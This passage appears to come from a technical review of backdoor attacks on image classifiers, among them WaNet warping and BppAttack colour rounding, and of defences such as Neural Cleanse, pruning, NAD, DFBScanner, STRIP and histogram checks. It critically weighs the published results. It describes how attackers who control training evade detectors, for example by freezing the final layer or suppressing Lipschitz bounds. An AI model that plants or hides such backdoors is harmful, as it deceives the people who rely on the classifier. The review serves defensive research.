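The first term is low when the classifier labels the patched pictures t, and the second keeps the patch small. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 30, 90, 94, 97, 99, 101, 103, 106, 110 and 115. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 6. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.48 times the median distance, which is 8.9 here. The class with a mask size of 30 has an index of 70/8.9, or 7.9, well above the threshold of 2.

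WaNet and BppAttack both evaded Neural Cleanse, which searches for a fixed mask and pattern and so can't reproduce WaNet's warp or BppAttack's rounding rule. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, WaNet's anomaly index was even lower than the clean network's. Wang and colleagues attribute BppAttack's success to a trigger that depends on the image, but the training method must also matter, because Neural Cleanse caught their network with the same trigger when they trained it in the ordinary way. It also caught WaNet when the network was trained without the noise mode. An attacker who relies on the transformation alone may therefore still be detected.

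Nguyen and Tran's all-to-all networks also passed Neural Cleanse, but this is weak evidence that warping evades the defence. Neural Cleanse looks for one class that differs from the rest, and in an all-to-all attack every class is a target.

Universal Litmus Patterns, another early method, learns a set of test images and uses a network's outputs on them to tell whether it is backdoored. Wang and colleagues trained the patterns on 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks, but the patterns detected none of their five BppAttack networks. They note that the method assumes the trigger is a small patch. Training on the wrong kind of backdoor may explain the failure, since a weight-based detector that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained on WaNet networks recognised other WaNet networks almost perfectly.

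### Pruning the network

Fine-pruning (2018) assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that stay dormant on clean pictures. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, ranks the neurons in one layer by their average activity and removes the least active ones first. If the assumption is correct, the attack success rate falls sharply while accuracy is still high.

This did not happen with WaNet on any of the four datasets. For BppAttack, the ASR stayed close to accuracy or above it on three datasets, and on CelebA it was slightly below accuracy but still above 50%. This is possibly because the neurons that detect a slight bend or small colour steps also respond to edges and shading in clean pictures, so they are never dormant. Both teams report results at every stage of pruning, which makes this their most convincing evidence of resistance. However, the full method also retrains the pruned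 network on clean pictures, and neither team describes doing so.

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), by Zheng and colleagues, removes any channel whose Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the channel can magnify a change in its input, is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average for its layer. If the average is 3, the standard deviation 0.5 and the cutoff three standard deviations, CLP removes every channel with a bound above 4.5. Of the 18 defences that Wu and colleagues classify as applied after training, only CLP needs neither clean pictures nor the training data.

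This rule almost eliminated a WaNet backdoor in the original study. It compares channels only within a layer, so it can remove a channel with a bound of 5 from one layer even if ordinary channels in another layer reach 6. That could explain why it worked on WaNet, even though Tajalli and colleagues measured similar highest bounds on CIFAR-10 for WaNet (6.33) and a clean network (6.09). BppAttack's highest bound was 9.42, which should make it an easier target, though a high bound alone doesn't prove that pruning would remove the backdoor.

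An attacker who controls training can prepare for the rule. In a network backdoored by Grond, which does this, the highest bound was 3.60, well below the clean network's, and the backdoor still worked.

### A removal that ruined the classifier

Wang and colleagues also describe BppAttack as resilient to Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). This defence fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean pictures to make a "teacher". It then retrains the suspect network to classify clean pictures correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps, which show where in a picture the internal channels respond most. In their test, the defender had 5% of the clean training data.

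| Dataset | BA before | BA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.54% | 39.14% | 99.91% | 12.07% |
| GTSRB | 99.25% | 14.21% | 99.96% | 2.15% |
| CelebA | 79.06% | 67.52% | 99.99% | 47.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor did not survive in any useful sense. If a network with no backdoor and 39.14% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 7% of pictures from other classes to the target class. The figure would be about 10% if the count included pictures already in the target class. The measured 12.07% is close to both. On GTSRB, 2.15% is about what a network would score by spreading its answers evenly over 43 classes.

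NAD therefore removed the backdoor on these two datasets, but the repair failed because it also destroyed most of the classifier's ability, leaving it unusable. This does not make the attack resilient, because the backdoor no longer worked.

On CelebA, however, about a quarter of BppAttack's effect remained after NAD, if the baseline of about 28% from Duan and colleagues' face task applies here.

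The tuning matters because retraining can damage useful features along with the backdoor. Wang and colleagues used NAD's default settings, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten every two epochs. The starting rate was ten times the one Nguyen and Tran used to train WaNet from scratch. A defender with clean pictures would see the accuracy fall to 39%, reject the result and try a lower rate. The claim of resilience therefore requires evidence that the ASR remains high at every setting that preserves accuracy. A single run that ruined the network can't settle whether a gentler setting would have worked.

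### Searching without assuming a patch

Several later methods try to reconstruct the trigger without requiring it to be a patch. FeatureRE (2022) assumes that images carrying the trigger produce similar features inside the classifier, even when their pixel changes differ. It trains a small network to alter images slightly so that the classifier assigns them to the target class and a selected group of internal features takes nearly the same values in all of them. This assumption is plausible because Karayalçin and colleagues found that one internal direction often controls the backdoor, even for BppAttack.

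UNICORN (2023) searches for another way of representing pictures in which the trigger becomes a simple mask and pattern. For example, FTrojan's trigger changes nearly every pixel but only two frequency coefficients per block. BTI-DBF (2024) first identifies the features that the network needs for clean pictures, then trains a generator to preserve those features and change the others, which are likely to include the backdoor.

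In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested FeatureRE and several other methods on 1,200 backdoored networks and 210 clean ones. The attacks included WaNet, BppAttack, ISSBA and LIRA, along with patches and blends. The paper also introduced DFBScanner, which examines only the network's final layer.

| Method | Caught, CIFAR-10 | Caught, GTSRB | Caught, all datasets | Clean networks flagged | Time per CIFAR-10 network |
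|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 52.78% | 54.16% | 45.33% | 13.81% | 383 seconds |
| FeatureRE | 26.67% | 37.08% | 43.67% | 12.86% | 381 seconds |
| BARBIE | 86.19% | 86.67% | 87.85% | 59.05% | 177 seconds |
| Average final-layer weight | 56.67% | 75.69% | 64.08% | 11.43% | 0.18 milliseconds |
| DFBScanner | 88.33% | 99.03% | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1.14 milliseconds |

The overall figure for Neural Cleanse must be a mistake, because it is lower than its result on every dataset. The results for the four datasets add up to 700 of the 1,200 networks, or 58.3%. Neural Cleanse therefore did better overall than FeatureRE, although only FeatureRE drops the assumption that triggers are patches. The test pools all attacks, so FeatureRE may still do better on some transformation triggers. BARBIE, which looks for backdoored features in the later layers, detected most backdoors but also flagged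 more than half of the clean networks.

Tajalli and colleagues tested ten defences, including FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and Lipschitz pruning, and found that the outcome depended on the attack as well as the defence. A defence's success was most closely linked to the kind of trace it is designed to detect, so failing to find a backdoor with one method is weak evidence that a network is clean.

### Reading the final layer

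DFBScanner relies on how training changes a classifier's final layer. This layer computes the score for class t as w_t · features + b_t, where w_t is a list of weights and b_t is a constant called the bias. When a triggered picture is labelled t but the network gives t a probability of only 0.1, one training step moves w_t by an amount proportional to 0.9 times the picture's features. Thousands of such steps can leave the target class with unusual weights or an unusual bias, whatever the trigger looks like.

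The anomaly differs between network designs. With BppAttack, the target class in an EfficientNet had the largest average weight and the largest bias. In a Pre-activation ResNet18, its average weight looked ordinary, but more of its weights had very low values. Yu and colleagues therefore defined 62 indicators, including averages, spreads and similarities between classes, and selected the useful ones for each network design. DFBScanner flags a network when its pattern of scores differs too much from the average pattern of clean networks.

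DFBScanner's published detection rates combine all the attacks, but on GTSRB they still imply a minimum rate for each one. That test had 720 backdoored networks, 72 per attack, and DFBScanner missed seven. Even if all seven were BppAttack networks, it caught 65 of 72, or 90%. The same minimum applies to WaNet. On CIFAR-10, it missed 21 networks, and each attack had only 18, so it could have missed every network with a given attack.

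Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the indicators and thresholds. Few defenders could train that many, but the scanner worked almost as well when it was set up with a random half of the attacks. Its detection rate on the full CIFAR-10 set fell from 90.16% to 88.17%. They also tried the scanner without reference networks, by looking for outliers in a collection of clean and backdoored networks. On CIFAR-10, it found 17 of 18 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 126 clean ones.

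DFBScanner is weak against an attacker who controls training. If the attacker keeps a clean network's final layer fixed and trains only the earlier layers on poisoned data, the final layer contains no trace of the backdoor. DFBScanner caught only 11.7% of the networks backdoored this way on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. Keeping the final layer fixed also lowered BA by 2 to 3 percentage points and ASR by 8 to 9 points.

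### Can another trigger reach a repaired backdoor?

Most tests of removal apply the original trigger again and report the new ASR. Abad and colleagues argue that a low figure can be misleading because other triggers may still activate the backdoor. Like Karayalçin and colleagues, they take the average difference between triggered and clean features as the backdoor's direction d. They then use a PGD search to alter each clean picture so as to increase

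−L(f(x), target class) + β · (features of x) · d

The first term favours the target class, and the second favours features that move in the direction the original trigger would move them.

They repaired CIFAR-10 networks with NAD and with BAN, which fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons to expose the backdoor. "Alternative" in the table means an image altered by their search.

| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
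|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Generated for each picture (Input-Aware) | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Both repairs nearly eliminated the response to WaNet's original warp, yet the search for alternative triggers still reached the target class in most pictures. The repaired networks are therefore vulnerable, but the backdoor may not be the cause, because this kind of search can also fool clean networks. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers have no effect on clean networks, but they do not report running the search on clean networks, or towards other classes in the repaired ones. If the search succeeded equally often in those tests, the alternative triggers would simply be adversarial examples.

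One of their results makes that explanation more likely. Before any repair, WaNet's warp worked on only 60.29% of pictures in their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while the search worked on 100%. A search without the backdoor term reached 99.07% with changes of at most 8 units out of 255, so the backdoor's direction evidently wasn't necessary for success. The search with the backdoor term did move the features further along that direction, which supports their view, but the direction may also represent the target class itself.

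*Lilith* provides better evidence that a backdoor can respond to triggers that were not used in training. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no access to the victim's network, the ASR was 99.5% for the training pattern and 97.1% for a family of new ones. Random variations from the same restricted family reached 75.0%, while variations outside it reached only 10.1%. The backdoor therefore responds to a range of related patterns, but not to arbitrary changes to the picture. These patterns are blended into the picture, so the result may not apply directly to warping or colour rounding.

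Augmentation during training sometimes moved a rotation backdoor to new angles instead of removing it, and attackers could use those angles without searching for a special change to each picture. A defender who repairs a network should therefore test it on a range of angles, warps or bit depths, and run the same tests on a clean network.

### Checking incoming pictures

A service that can't inspect or retrain its model can still examine the pictures it receives. STRIP (2019) assumes that a trigger survives when the defender blends the picture with others. It overlays an incoming picture on a series of clean ones, classifies each mixture and measures the entropy of the answers:

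H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

Ten equally likely classes give an entropy of 3.32 bits. If the network gives one class 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The network's predictions for a clean picture usually vary because the overlays hide its content. If the picture contains a strong patch, the network keeps predicting the target class, so the entropy is low.

Blending destroys a whole-image trigger more easily. If a pixel has the value 99 in a rounded picture and 142 in a clean one, the average is 120.5, which falls between the permitted levels of 115 and 123. Blending also mixes WaNet's slightly bent edges with the edges of another picture. Both Nguyen and Tran, and Wang and colleagues, found that their backdoored networks had entropy in the same range as clean ones.

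Grad-CAM makes a heat map of the areas that contributed most to an answer. It weights the channels of a late layer by their effect on the class score and adds up their grids. Defences such as SentiNet and Februus use the map to find a suspicious region, assuming the trigger occupies one. They fail against a bend or a rounding rule because neither trigger is confined to such a region. The published heat maps for both attacks resemble those of clean networks, though this evidence consists of example pictures rather than detection rates.

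The fragility that lets these triggers evade STRIP also makes them vulnerable to purification, which alters each incoming picture enough to damage a trigger before the model classifies it. For example, Miah and Bi's method of shrinking pictures and rebuilding the detail disables WaNet's trigger, and mild JPEG compression disables FTrojan's, with some loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

The service could also classify each picture before and after compression and flag it if the answer changes. *LADDER*'s figures imply that this would flag at least 90% of FTrojan's pictures and at least 3.3% of clean ones. If one picture in 1,000 carried the trigger, the service would flag more than 30 clean pictures for every one with the trigger. Purifying every picture avoids these false alarms but reduces accuracy.

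Purifying input images works less well if the attacker has prepared for it. In *Lilith*, the attack success rate stayed high after JPEG compression, resizing and added noise. Purifying images was generally less effective at stopping the attack than changing the network's features, but changing the features often reduced accuracy more.

### Checking the colour depth

A histogram, which counts how often each pixel value occurs, can reveal BppAttack's trigger without a neural network. The default five-bit trigger leaves only 32 possible values, which begin 0, 8, 16, 25, 33, 41, 49, 58 and 66 when stored as whole numbers. The histogram of a triggered picture therefore has bars separated by seven or eight empty values.

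If the 1,024 values in one channel of a CIFAR-10 picture were random and evenly spread from 0 to 255, about 251 different values would appear. Real pictures usually have fewer, so counting different values isn't enough to detect rounding. For example, a dark photograph with values only from 20 to 45 has at most 26 different values even without rounding. A better check also measures how many pixels have one of the 32 values that rounding permits.

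| One channel of a picture | Different values | Pixels on the 32 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Varied photograph | Up to 256 | About one in eight |
| Dark photograph, values 20 to 45 | Up to 26 | About one in nine |
| Rounded to five bits, with or without dithering | Up to 32 | All |
| Rounded, then shrunk to half its width and height | Up to 125 | Depends on the picture |
| Plain grey card with the value 99 | 1 | All |

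Equivalently, the defender can apply the undithered rounding rule and see whether the picture stays the same. The defender can repeat the check with 16 and 64 levels to cover other bit depths.

Wang and colleagues suggest that checking colour depth could detect their attack, but they do not test this. The check should work almost perfectly on unaltered files produced by their method. In a real service, its performance would depend on how images are altered before they reach the service and how many harmless images have few colours.

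Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so 99 and 107 can become 103, which isn't one of the rounded levels. JPEG compression and rotation by a small angle also move values off these levels. The defender therefore has to check the file before processing it, and may still miss the rounding if someone has already resized or compressed the picture. The same processing can damage the trigger, but an attacker who controls training could train the network to recognise rounded pictures after compression.

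False alarms are likely for icons, simple drawings and pictures from devices that use five bits per channel. Plain areas can also match by chance, as the grey card does. A service could send such pictures for review instead of rejecting them. Someone checking a training set can also use the labels. Harmless pictures with reduced colours should be spread over several classes, while the poisoned ones in an all-to-one attack all have the same label.
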